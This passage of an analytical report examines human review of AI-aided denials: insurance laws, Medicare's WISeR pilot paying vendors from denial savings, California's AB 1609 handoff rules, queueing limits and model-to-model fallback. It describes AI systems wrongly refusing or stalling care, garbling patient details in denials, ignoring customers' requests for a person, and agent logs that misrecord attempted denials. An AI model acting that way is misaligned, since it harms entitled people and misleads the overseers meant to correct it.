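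A sixth law, Washington's SB 5395, in force since June 2026, sets out in more detail what the reviewer must do. According to The National Law Review, the reviewer has to consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also report the percentage of their denials that AI aided. No law can guarantee a careful review, but a regulator with that figure and the results of appeals can at least check whether AI-aided denials are overturned on appeal more often than others.

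### When the patient has to ask for a person

The state laws above require human review whether or not the patient knows about it. Other rules provide human review only after someone objects.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains both kinds of protection. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a ban that applies even if no one invokes it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person has a right to human intervention but must request it, so a wrongful automated denial can take effect and stand if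 she doesn't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under that proposal, people would still have to request human intervention.

The best figures on how many people use such a right come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that people on Medicare, the US health program for older and disabled people, can choose instead of the government-run version. Federal rules rather than state insurance laws govern these plans' coverage decisions. The figures for 2024 are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health-policy research group:

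- Requests denied in full or in part: 4.1 million, or 7.7% of the total
- Denials appealed: 11.5%, or about 472,000
- Appeals that overturned the denial at least in part: 80.7%, or about 381,000
- Denials upheld on appeal: about 91,000
- Denials never appealed: 4.1 million × 0.885 = about 3.6 million

These counts treat a partial grant as a denial, unlike the benefits office's case file. About 27% of the 4.1 million were partial.

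Appeals succeeded 80.7% of the time, even though a person had already reviewed many of the denials. Federal rules require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review a medical-necessity denial before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. The high success rate looks bad for the insurers, but a successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. In that case, the patient was entitled to the care, but the plan may still have applied its rules correctly.

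Appeals aren't a random sample of denials, so their 80.7% success rate can't be applied to the 3.6 million unappealed denials to conclude that 2.9 million more people should have received their care. Doctors and patients choose which denials to fight, and they are more likely to appeal when the treatment is expensive, the file is strong, or the doctor's office has staff to do the paperwork. Some drop a request because a cheaper treatment will do. But a patient may also give up because she is too ill to appeal or doesn't know that she can, and her case could be as strong as any that succeeded.

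The appeal figures alone barely narrow down what share of the 4.1 million denials were wrongful. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the success rate stayed above 80%. If patients had been appealing only the few denials they could win, the additional appeals should have noticeably lowered the success rate. This suggests that some of the unappealed denials could also have been won, at least among those patients came closest to appealing, although the mix of services and patients may also have changed.

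Comparing insurers doesn't help correct for which denials people choose to appeal. If people appealed their strongest cases first, the insurer with the lowest appeal rate should lose the largest share of its appeals. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and it also lost the smallest share of its appeals, 51.0%. At Centene, 95.5% of appeals succeeded. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, but the spread among insurers is wide enough to rule out any simple formula. To find out how many unappealed denials were wrong, somebody would have to review some of them. Independent physicians could estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points by deciding a random sample of 400 afresh.

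If the benefits office's applicants appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate, and those wrongly declined were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, about 58 of the 500 wrongful declines each month would reach a reviewer. Automatic review would reach every wrongful decline that the agent recorded as a denial, but it would cost more. At half an hour each, a second review of all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials would occupy about 1,000 full-time physicians. That is a lot, though perhaps reasonable for plans with 33 million members.

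### Automatic forwarding and the dismissal gap

Medicare Advantage has an automatic handoff, but only after an appeal. If a plan upholds all or part of its denial, federal rules require it to send the part it upheld to an independent reviewer under contract to the government. The patient doesn't have to ask again.

The forwarding requirement is a strong protection for the few people it reaches. Denials that were appealed and fully upheld by plans made up about 2% of all denials in 2024. The 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed didn't qualify, because plans forward a denial only after someone appeals it.

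The rules handle delay fairly well at the appeal stage. A plan that misses its deadline for deciding an appeal must forward the case as if it had upheld the denial, so stalling triggers the handoff. If the plan misses its deadline on the original request, the silence counts as a denial, but nobody else sees the case unless the patient appeals.

Dismissals are a gap in this arrangement. A plan can dismiss an appeal without deciding whether the care was necessary, for example because the appeal was late or the person who filed it had no authority to do so. If a patient's daughter appeals on her behalf but never sends in the form appointing the daughter as representative, the plan can dismiss the appeal. It has not upheld the denial, so it doesn't have to forward the case. The patient or her representative can ask the independent reviewer to look at the dismissal, but again someone has to know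 the procedure and use it.

An independent person sees the case only if the plan records "upheld" rather than "dismissed", and the plan chooses which to record. The benefits office's shield avoided a similar problem by ignoring the agent's label. Many dismissals are no doubt correct, and an appeals system has to be able to reject a filing from someone unconnected to the case. A rule that forwarded dismissals too would send the independent reviewer some late and defective filings, but she could probably dispose of most of them quickly.

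### WISeR pays vendors from the savings

A six-year Medicare pilot that began in January 2026 combines a human-review rule with an unusually direct reward for denying care. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model brings prior authorization for selected services to traditional Medicare, where it had been rare. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) hired one technology company for each of six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The companies use AI to check requests for 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for severe wounds.

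CMS had reason to look at these services because traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from $2.4 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). Skin substitutes accounted for most of the increase, mainly because their average price rose more than ninefold. About 207,500 people in the six states used at least one of the services in 2024. Most of the patients affected need treatment for pain, not skin substitutes.

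The vendors earn a percentage of the money Medicare saves when their reviews prevent care they judge wasteful or inappropriate, so an approval earns them no share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records, puts the share at up to 20%. EFF reviewed the contracts and manuals that CMS released and found that vendors earn money on the requests they deny unless an appeal reverses the denial. Quality scores based on speed and accuracy are supposed to discourage bad denials, but a low score cuts the payment by only 5% to 10%.

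That penalty is weak. In 2024, for example, a nerve stimulator cost Medicare about $17,200 on average, counting everything it paid for at the same visit. At the full 20%, a denial that stands would earn the vendor $3,440, or about $3,100 after the largest quality penalty. The risk of reversal doesn't lower this much either. In traditional Medicare's older prior-authorization programs, according to KFF, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed fewer than 2% of all denials. If WISeR's rate were similar, a vendor with poor scores could expect roughly $3,000 from each such denial, before its own costs. WISeR's reversal rate may well be higher, and a real contract has more terms, but a 10% deduction can't offset a payment that the vendor receives only when it denies a request.

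CMS also relies on other safeguards. An appropriately licensed clinician must make every recommendation not to pay, using standardized, evidence-based procedures. CMS audits the vendors' decisions and can reduce their payments or remove them from the program for inappropriate denials. Providers with high approval rates may earn an exemption from the reviews. Removal would hurt a vendor far more than a quality deduction, so how much these safeguards deter bad denials depends mostly on whether vendors believe CMS would remove them.

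The system does approve some requests quickly. The chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, says in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* that 88% of cases whose clinical data support an approval get an immediate yes. These quick approvals are how the one-sided rule is meant to work, but the figure comes from the vendor and leaves out cases in which its software didn't find enough support.

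### Delays, disputed denials and corrective action

CMS had promised that vendors would respond within 72 hours, but requests that weren't approved immediately often waited much longer. Internal status reports obtained by EFF show that vendors missed this deadline for a significant number of requests in the first months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for epidural injections at one point, according to a senator's report cited by CBS News. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent 10 hours on the road for one injection because he didn't learn about the new approval requirement until he arrived at the clinic.

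These delays are also declines while they last, since the patient goes without treatment. The clinician requirement doesn't cover them because it applies when a vendor recommends non-payment, and a request that sits in a queue for weeks has no recommendation for a clinician to check.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software wasn't fully functional or tested. CMS kept to its start date, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve all requests until the missing parts were ready. This protected patients from the unfinished software but gave up the savings. By March, however, providers in Ohio were complaining about long waits and a lack of communication.

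Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, the Washington vendor, denied more requests than it approved. CMS picked services it considered prone to misuse, so a high denial rate doesn't prove error. But Virtix's rate was more than twice those KFF reports for 2024, which were 22.9% in traditional Medicare's existing programs and 7.7% in Medicare Advantage.

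Some denials look clearly wrong from doctors' accounts. A radiologist in Tulsa told CBS News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in the neck and received a denial for the mid-back. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details, while Humata's chief executive said he hadn't heard of any such errors. A person could have made the same mistakes. Either way, if a clinician reviewed these denials as CMS requires, they missed errors they could have caught by checking the file.

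CMS asked four of the six vendors for information or corrective action plans, according to EFF's index of the released records. In the best-known case, CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan after it missed the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Virtix told Healthcare Dive that it hadn't received a corrective action plan. This may be a dispute about terms, since the vendor has to write the plan.

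The finding against Virtix was about lateness, not about whether its denials were right. Deadlines are much easier to enforce than accuracy, because a timestamp shows that a vendor took 80 hours, while judging a denial requires a second clinician to read the file. A vendor could try to satisfy CMS by deciding faster, but because its pay is tied to denials, faster decisions wouldn't necessarily be better.

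The program is still in place after the Senate voted 46–50 in July 2026 against taking up a resolution to overturn it. CMS planning documents from 2025 list cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services the program could add later. For urgent care of that kind, a delay of a few days can matter as much as a denial.

### The October 2026 study of WISeR

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first independent measurement of WISeR's effect in October 2026, as a research letter in *JAMA*. According to HealthDay (2026), they used a database of more than 310 million patient records from hospitals and clinics nationwide to count, by state and month, the visits at which traditional Medicare patients received a WISeR service.

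Neprash and Barnett used a method called difference-in-differences. They calculated the change in use in the six WISeR states from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026, then subtracted the change over the same period in the other 44 states and the District of Columbia. The difference is the program's effect if use would have moved in parallel in both groups without the program.

| Service | Change in monthly visits relative to other states | Percentage change |
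|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other WISeR services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

Combining the two rows gives a fall of about 16%. If the changes are averages for each state, they add up to about 6,000 fewer visits in the six states over six months, counting only the hospitals and clinics in the database.

WISeR probably caused most of this. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that didn't need prior authorization, which makes a general decline in care in those states a less likely explanation. CMS also chose the states with evaluation in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service, each can be compared with states outside the program in the same claims-processing region.

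The 19.5% figure needs more caution than the 15.0% because Medicare also cut its payment rates for skin substitutes nationwide on the day WISeR started. CMS expected the cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. The cut cancels out of the comparison only if it affected both groups of states equally. KFF found that skin-substitute spending per person in 2024 was $674 in Oklahoma, $143 in Ohio and $310 nationwide, so the effects may have varied considerably by state. The comparison for epidural injections doesn't have this problem.

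The letter can't show whether the patients needed the missing care, which Neprash called "the key question we can't yet answer". Counts of visits can't show whether the 15% drop removed injections that would have done nothing for the patients, as CMS wanted, or ones that would have relieved serious pain, which would be under-service.

The six months of data also can't show how the care was lost. A vendor may have denied the request, or answered so late that the treatment fell outside those six months. Or the doctor may never have asked, because the paperwork wasn't worth the trouble or because she had stopped offering the procedure. In that case, the vendor's records contain no denial for a clinician's review or an appeal to correct. The 20,000 denials in EFF's records don't settle the question, since they cover different providers and months, and some of those patients may have had the treatment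 after a second request.

Some patients may have gotten care elsewhere. Curry told CBS News that he might go to Kansas for future injections. If he did, his visit could count in the study as one fewer in Oklahoma and one more in a comparison state, even though he still got treated. A New Jersey doctor said one of her patients had gone to the hospital for more expensive care by the time the approval came through.

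The comparison also does not isolate the AI's effect. Before 2026 most of these services needed no prior authorization in traditional Medicare, so the study measures the combined effect of the new requirement, the software, the clinicians, the vendors' pay and a rushed launch. Human reviewers working with paper forms might have produced the same drop. To separate these effects, researchers would need the vendors' files showing the date of each request, the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision and the result of any appeal, linked to the treatment the patient eventually received. They would still need another source, such as a survey of doctors, to identify requests that doctors never made.

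## Handing the case over: contents, queues and fallback systems

Laws, shields and confidence thresholds can all send a case to a person. That person can correct the agent's error only if they receive the case file, have the authority to decide the case, and get to it in time.

### What travels with the case

CHAP, the draft standard from Shahid and colleagues, records each stage of shared work as a separate entry in a log that people and agents can add to but not rewrite. Its events include abstention, in which an agent records that it shouldn't decide, and escalation, which sends the case on. Here is one way to apply CHAP's events to the renewal with the misfiled pay slip:

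| Step | What happens in the renewal | CHAP event |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the case | The system holds the denial, saves the file as it stands, and keeps the applicant's current benefit and filing date | Pause and snapshot |
| Record why the agent isn't deciding | The log shows that the office's rule on missing documents stopped a denial | Abstention, but only if the agent asked for help itself |
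| Pass the case on | A caseworker gets the applicant's own words, the agent's searches, the proposed denial with its reason, and the trigger | Escalation |
| Tell the applicant | She learns who has her case and when to expect a decision | The office adds this message |
| Confirm receipt | A named caseworker accepts the case | Acceptance |
| Decide | The caseworker finds the pay slip and replaces the denial with an approval | Override |
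| Return the decision | Software renews the benefit, notifies the applicant and reports the correction to the team that maintains the agent | Completion |

The caseworker needs the applicant's own words because the agent's summary may contain the mistake. If the applicant wrote "I sent my pay slip two weeks ago" and the agent passes on "no proof of income provided", the caseworker has no reason to look further. The agent also needs to record where it searched, for example "searched the new case number only", so that the caseworker knows where to look next. "Searched for proof of income, none found" sounds thorough but leaves out that information.

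The log also needs an accurate label for the second step. In the renewal, the agent tried to deny the request and a rule stopped it, so the log shouldn't call this an abstention. Shahid and colleagues want a log to distinguish abstention from silence, timeout and failure, and an office should add interception to that list. Otherwise, an agent that keeps trying to turn people away can look the same in the log as one that asks for help when it is unsure, because both can produce the same number of handoffs.

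The message to the applicant should also explain what happens to her benefit in the meantime, how she can add documents, and what the office will do if it misses its deadline. If it says only that someone is looking into her case, she can't tell whether the case has been handed to a person or has stalled.

CHAP can store a person's correction as a structured comparison of the agent's draft with the final version, along with a reason and tags. Tags are much easier to count than free-text comments. If the caseworker tags her correction "document under old case number" and fifty other corrections carry the same tag, the office knows to fix the search.

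In Shahid and colleagues' example of a refund case, the first reviewer changes the credit, and the new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to agree. A different agent then issues the credit through a tool call. If that call failed, the log would contain two approvals, but the customer would not have received the credit. The benefits office should therefore close the renewal only when the account shows the renewed benefit.

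CHAP is still at version 0.2. Two working implementations pass the same tests, and Shahid and colleagues consider the draft stable enough for early pilots but not yet for formal conformance claims. The tests check whether programs exchange messages correctly, not whether applicants get better decisions.

### When the user asks for a person

The applicant can also trigger the handoff herself by asking for a person. She may know something that the agent and the monitor have no record of, for example that she already sent the pay slip. The software only has to recognize a button press or a phrase. But some people never ask, and others ask before the agent has had a chance to help.

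California's AB 1609, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, makes this request a legal trigger (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a similar rule on October 20, 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) quotes the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, as saying that companies have used technology to ignore complaints and "stymie refunds". The details of the city's proposal below come from PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* and Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los "bucles sin salida"* (2026).

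| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Private businesses with over $500 million in national gross annual revenue | Businesses that use automated customer service, except those under exclusive federal jurisdiction, such as airlines |
| What the customer does | Uses a common command, prompt or menu choice, or simply asks | Takes a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", without giving a reason |
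| Time limit | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | None |
| If nobody is free | The appointment | Another route to a person, such as a phone number, a form or a message with a stated response time |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |
| Records | No specific requirement | Three years of logs |

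AB 1609 also limits how long customers can be kept waiting after they reach a person, to 15 minutes at a time and one hour in total. But these limits, like the 15-minute limit for reaching someone, require only a "good faith effort". A company meets that standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to comply, so it can miss the limits for many customers without breaking the law. Only public prosecutors can enforce the act, although National Law Review notes that customers may still be able to sue over a violation under California's unfair-competition law.

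The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. A thousand missed requests could cost a company almost $10 million if each one counts, but at most $5,000 if a year of missed requests counts as one violation. Business groups asked lawmakers to rule out counting by call. The final text doesn't rule it out, but it doesn't define a violation either.

A button or a time limit doesn't ensure that the person who answers can help. California defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support to customers, but doesn't require the agent to be able to change a decision or see what the chatbot did. A company could comply by connecting a customer to someone who reads from the same script as the software. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, raises this doubt about New York's plan, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping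 Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. Requiring the agent to have the case record and the power to decide would probably help customers more than shortening the time limit.

New York's proposal would provide stronger evidence because it would require logs of whether each automated conversation offered a transfer, whether the customer used it, and whether they then reached a person, joined a queue or got another contact route. An inspector could use these logs to count ignored requests directly. An early version of AB 1609 would have produced some of the same information by requiring a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a person, but legislators removed that requirement.

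The city would also prohibit companies from advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their question, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Steven Fulop, who heads a business group in the city, asks how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. His objection to this part of the rule is fair, because it requires the kind of judgment that is hard to make with a monitor. The objection doesn't apply to the single-step transfer, since anyone can check whether a customer who pressed 0 reached a person.

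The single-step rule would also forbid request counters like the one in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, which can ignore a customer's first request for a person. California's wording is looser, but the 15 minutes start at the first request, so waiting for a second one uses up some of that time.

Benefits offices aren't private businesses, so AB 1609 doesn't cover them. It also exempts hospitals' communications about care, billing and prior authorization.

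The main objection to the California law is to its limits on waiting time. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce argued on behalf of a coalition of business groups that rigid limits push staff to put speed ahead of accuracy and make it harder to take urgent calls first (CalChamber, 2026). Its letter from May said that a cap on total waiting time may leave complicated cases unresolved or wrongly resolved (CalChamber, 2026). By then, legislators had already loosened the limits from 5 minutes per hold and 10 minutes in total. The Chamber has an obvious interest in weaker rules, but the arithmetic of queues partly supports its point about speed.

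### How congestion limits every trigger

Suppose one caseworker decides an average of 6 cases an hour and cases arrive at random. If arrivals average λ an hour and she can finish μ an hour, the average time from arrival to decision is

1/(μ − λ) hours.

The formula assumes that λ is below μ, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that the queue has run long enough to settle. At 5 arrivals an hour, the average time is 1/(6 − 5) = 1 hour. At 5.7, it is 1/0.3 = 3.3 hours. A 14% increase in cases more than triples the average time, even though the average review still takes 10 minutes.

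| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the caseworker is busy | Average time to a decision | Cases that wait over 15 minutes for her to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 24% |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 65% |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3.3 hours | 88% |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 96% |
| 6 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

The delay comes from uneven arrivals. If eight cases arrive in one hour, the caseworker falls two behind, and she can catch up only in an hour when fewer than six arrive. At 95% capacity she has little spare time, so each busy hour delays cases for a long time afterwards.

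An office can't judge a trigger only by how many wrongful declines it catches. The benefits office's trigger caught 450 of its 500 wrongful declines a month and sent 1,400 cases to caseworkers. With two caseworkers, each working 168 hours a month and deciding 6 cases an hour, the average case takes 19 minutes from handoff to decision. If the office makes the trigger more sensitive, so that it catches 475 wrongful declines but fires on 15% of the other requests instead of 10%, caseworkers receive 1,900 cases and the average time rises to about 90 minutes.

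Waiting an hour and a half is no hardship for someone renewing a food benefit. But the two caseworkers can finish at most 2,016 cases a month, so another 116 referrals a month would take up all their time and the backlog would grow without limit. If one of them were ill for a month, it would grow immediately. The trigger would still fire on the same cases, but more and more applicants would wait for decisions that the office doesn't have the staff to make.

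Larger teams finish cases much sooner, even when each caseworker is just as busy. If one caseworker receives 5 cases an hour, the average case is finished an hour after it arrives. If ten caseworkers share a queue of 50 cases an hour, the average falls to 13 minutes, and only 4% of cases wait more than 15 minutes to be started. A lone caseworker who wanted to start 90% of her cases within 15 minutes could accept fewer than two an hour. California's revenue floor makes sense for this reason, since a company with a large call center can keep its staff busy and still meet the limit.

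The same arithmetic supports the Chamber's objection. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, a caseworker who cuts her reviews from 10 minutes to 8 reduces the average time from 3 hours 20 minutes to 33 minutes. Few other changes she could make would improve the figures as much, so a manager with a deadline would be tempted to ask for shorter reviews. But the two minutes she cuts may be the time she needs to search under an old case number.

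Hiring a second caseworker would have a larger effect, and AB 1609 gives companies other ways to avoid hurried calls. They can book an appointment instead, and missing the limit on a bad day doesn't break the law. Appointments move work from busy hours to quiet ones, although they don't reduce the total. So the objection is a good reason to measure review quality along with waiting times. It is a weaker argument against having any limit, because without one a company can let people wait until they give up.

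### Learning when to defer under congestion

The basic escalation threshold assigns each review a fixed penalty. But in a busy office, each referral also delays the cases queued behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) builds this delay into the rule.

In their model, a language model answers each query and gives it a confidence level, for example by counting how many of several sampled answers agree. The system then either sends out the answer or refers the query to a queue of experts. It pays c_exp for each referral, c_e for each wrong answer it sends out, and c_hold for each query in the queue in each round. The best policy is to refer a query when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

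1 − M(b)/c_e,

where b is the number of queries already in the queue and M(b) is the full cost of adding one more. M(b) includes the review itself and the expected delay to later cases, so the threshold changes with the backlog and with the time left.

As before, a review costs 20 and a wrongful denial costs 1,000. If each waiting case also costs 10 a round and the caseworker finishes a case in half of the rounds, then M(b) in the last round, when there are no later arrivals to consider, is 20 + 10 × (2b + 1). With an empty queue, the agent may deny without review only if it is at least 97% likely to be right. This threshold drops to 77% with ten cases waiting and to 57% with twenty.

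The state agencies were right about 83% of the time. An agent no more accurate than that would have to hand over its denials when the queue was short, but could issue them unreviewed once ten cases were waiting. This minimizes total loss under these assumptions, but whether a person reviews an applicant's denial then depends on how many other people applied that week. An office that objects to this could reserve some caseworker time for the most harmful kinds of denial, or hire more staff.

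When the queue in the model is full, the system cannot refer the case and sends the language model's answer. That may be acceptable for a question about opening hours, but in the benefits office the answer is often a denial. This design would therefore issue the most unreviewed denials when the office was least able to correct them.

Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that no office knows at the start how accurate its agent is. An office learns whether the agent was right only in cases that are referred to an expert and reviewed. Suppose the first few denials for missing documents all turn out to be correct. A system that relied on this average would stop referring such denials, so experts would never review the wrongful ones that could change its estimate.

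Their algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy for each confidence level. Before any reviews, it assumes an accuracy of zero. In a planned run of 50,000 cases, if 98 of the first 100 reviewed answers at one level were correct, it would estimate accuracy at about 82%. With 980 correct out of 1,000, the estimate would be about 95%. The estimate rises only as reviews accumulate, so the system refers more cases early on and learns from them, while still accounting for the backlog.

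Saketos and colleagues prove that learning adds little to the total cost compared with a policy that knows every accuracy from the start. The added cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if no accuracy is too close to the threshold, and roughly with the square root of that number in the worst case. They tested the method on math problems and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts finished each case before the next round, but was essential to keeping the total cost low when cases piled up.

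These results assume that experts are always right and that the agent's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. The first assumption is reasonable for exam questions, which have answer keys, but a caseworker can make mistakes, and an agent's accuracy can shift after an update. The safest part to apply to casework is the requirement to review a type of denial many times before trusting the agent with it.

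### Grant, deny or keep waiting

If nobody has decided a case by its deadline, the office needs a default. Take the same costs again, with 80 for a wrongful grant, and suppose that the 1,000 for a wrongful denial represents a month without food benefits, so each day of waiting costs an entitled applicant about 33. For a case with a 30% chance that the applicant is entitled, the defaults compare as follows:

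| Default | Expected cost | Who gains from a slow queue |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for one month | 56 | Applicants who aren't entitled |
| Deny | 300 | An office that wants to save money, and an agent rewarded for denials |
| Keep waiting | 20 for the eventual review, plus 10 for each day until then | An office that wants to save money |

Waiting is cheaper than a provisional grant only if a caseworker will get to the case within about three and a half days. The days already waited don't affect this comparison, so an office can't use them to justify more waiting. It needs a realistic estimate of the remaining delay, which will be long if the queue is overloaded.

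The best default depends on the type of case. At these costs, a denial is better than a grant only when the applicant has less than about a 7% chance of being entitled, for example because her income is far over the limit. An office could therefore let clear denials take effect at the deadline and extend the benefit in cases where documents seem to be missing.

Defaults also affect how an office staffs its queue. The office saves money by employing too few caseworkers if unreviewed denials take effect automatically, but it has a reason to hire more if unreviewed requests lead to payment. Paying unreviewed requests also gives people a reason to file weak claims when they know the office is busy, though this is probably a smaller problem in a program where most applicants don't know how long the queue is.

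Unlike endless waiting, a denial gives the applicant something to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, when a plan misses its deadline on an original request, the request counts as denied and the applicant can appeal. If an office can't grant unanswered requests by default, it should set a date after which they count as denied and forward the appeals automatically.

Provisional grants don't suit help that is hard to reverse. An office can stop a food benefit after a month, but it can't undo an operation and may struggle to recover a large refund. Even for small sums, a demand for repayment can harm someone who has already spent the money on food. For the renewal, a sensible default would be to extend the benefit for a month without requiring repayment and keep the case in the queue, so a mistake would cost the office at most one month's benefit.

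AB 1609 has no such default. If no person is free, the customer gets an appointment, but her refund or cancellation stays undecided until the appointment and possibly afterwards.

### Passing the case to another model

A second model is usually available immediately, which makes it a tempting fallback when people are busy. Customer-service vendors already combine handoffs to other AI agents with handoffs to people. PYMNTS describes a partnership in which a Genesys virtual agent verifies a caller, hands work to a ServiceNow agent, and passes the full history to a person when needed. Salesforce lets companies set its agent to offer a transfer to a person if the issue isn't resolved within a fixed time.

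A fallback model helps only if it can do something the first model couldn't. If it has the same file, search tool and efficiency reward, it may well repeat the denial, and the matching answers will look more reliable than they are. For the renewal, the fallback model would need access to old case numbers.

Developers can use a similar arrangement when a safety classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, blocks a request. Passing the request to a less capable model could still give a harmless user a useful answer if the classifier misjudged her request, and the weaker model can do less damage if the classifier was right. But the product should tell the user about the switch. Otherwise, she may think a vague reply from the weaker model came from the model she chose, and not realize that her request was blocked.

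Passing work to another model can also reduce quality, even when the second model is better. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 500 programming tasks, switching partway through from a cheap model to a stronger one in the same family. The pairs were Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 for Claude, and Luna and Sol for GPT-5.6. The stronger model always received the files the cheap model had edited, but the researchers varied how much of the earlier conversation and tool use it could see. As controls, they calculated what each model would achieve alone and what it would cost to discard the cheap model's work and start again.

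| Who does the work, and what the stronger model receives | Claude: tasks solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: tasks solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Switch, with the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Switch, with the cheap model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
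| Switch, with the edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Switch, with a fresh start | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

When given the full record, the stronger model closed less than half of the gap between the two models. For Claude, this was also by far the most expensive option, and discarding the first attempt would have been cheaper and better. For GPT, a fresh start cost more than continuing from the full record but solved many more tasks. The success rates for a fresh start are those of the stronger model working alone, so they don't account for anything that carries over from the first attempt.

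The pattern reversed when the stronger model went first. Haiku solved 54.6% of tasks alone, 65.6% when given the full record of the stronger model's work, and 60.9% when given only the edited files. The GPT pair showed the same effect. A better model's record helps the model that takes over, while a record full of a weaker model's mistakes seems to mislead it.

The study covers only coding, and the switch came at preset points in the run rather than when the first model was struggling. In practice, triggers fire when a case is going badly, and the inherited record may be even worse then. Refusals may differ, because an agent that gives up early leaves a short record with few wrong turns.

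For the benefits office, the results suggest keeping the full record in the log but not necessarily showing all of it to the fallback model. The office could first give a stronger model the applicant's own words and the current state of her account, and let it search again without seeing the earlier conclusion that no pay slip exists. It could then compare the two results and send any disagreement to a caseworker. Repeating one search takes little time, so the office has less to lose from a fresh start than a programmer whose agent has been working for hours.

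### Services with no human staff

Many services have nobody to take a case, and AB 1609 wouldn't change that for most of them. It applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue and only during regular business hours, and its definition of services excludes those with a free version and a paid upgrade.

Such a service can still give the case to a second model, or apply a fixed rule that grants small and reversible requests. It can also save the case for someone who reads the queue later. A founder who reviews disputed refunds every Friday is slow, but she has the power to decide, so she may be more useful than a call center that answers in two minutes and can't change anything. The service only has to tell the customer to expect an answer on Friday.

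If nobody will read the case, the service should tell the user so. It can give her a file with her request, the agent's actions and the reason for the refusal, which she could take to a regulator, an ombudsman or a court. The service has sent the case to no one, so this isn't a handoff, but it leaves her better off than a false promise that a colleague will be in touch.

A service without reviewers also can't find out how often its agent wrongly declines requests. Under the pessimistic rule from Saketos and colleagues, an agent with no completed reviews has an assumed accuracy of zero, however long it has been running. This assumption is too strict for trivial requests but a reasonable starting point for decisions about someone's income or medical care. Until somebody has reviewed a fair number of its denials, the agent could collect documents and approve clear cases, but its refusals shouldn't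 be final.

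## Whether human reviewers correct wrongful refusals

A caseworker who receives a held denial may still sign it. Her review helps the applicant only if she sees enough evidence to notice the error, she has the time and authority to overrule the agent, and her employer does not reward her for agreeing with it. In the renewal with the misfiled pay slip, the caseworker had the evidence and the authority, but a target for cases closed per hour would have given her a reason to sign the denial without searching for the slip.

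Offices can easily assume that reviewers have the authority to override the system. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection briefing, lists this among the mistaken assumptions about human oversight, along with the belief that operators have a workable way to do so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds the requirement of self-control, which a tired caseworker may lack.

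### Cigna's bulk denials

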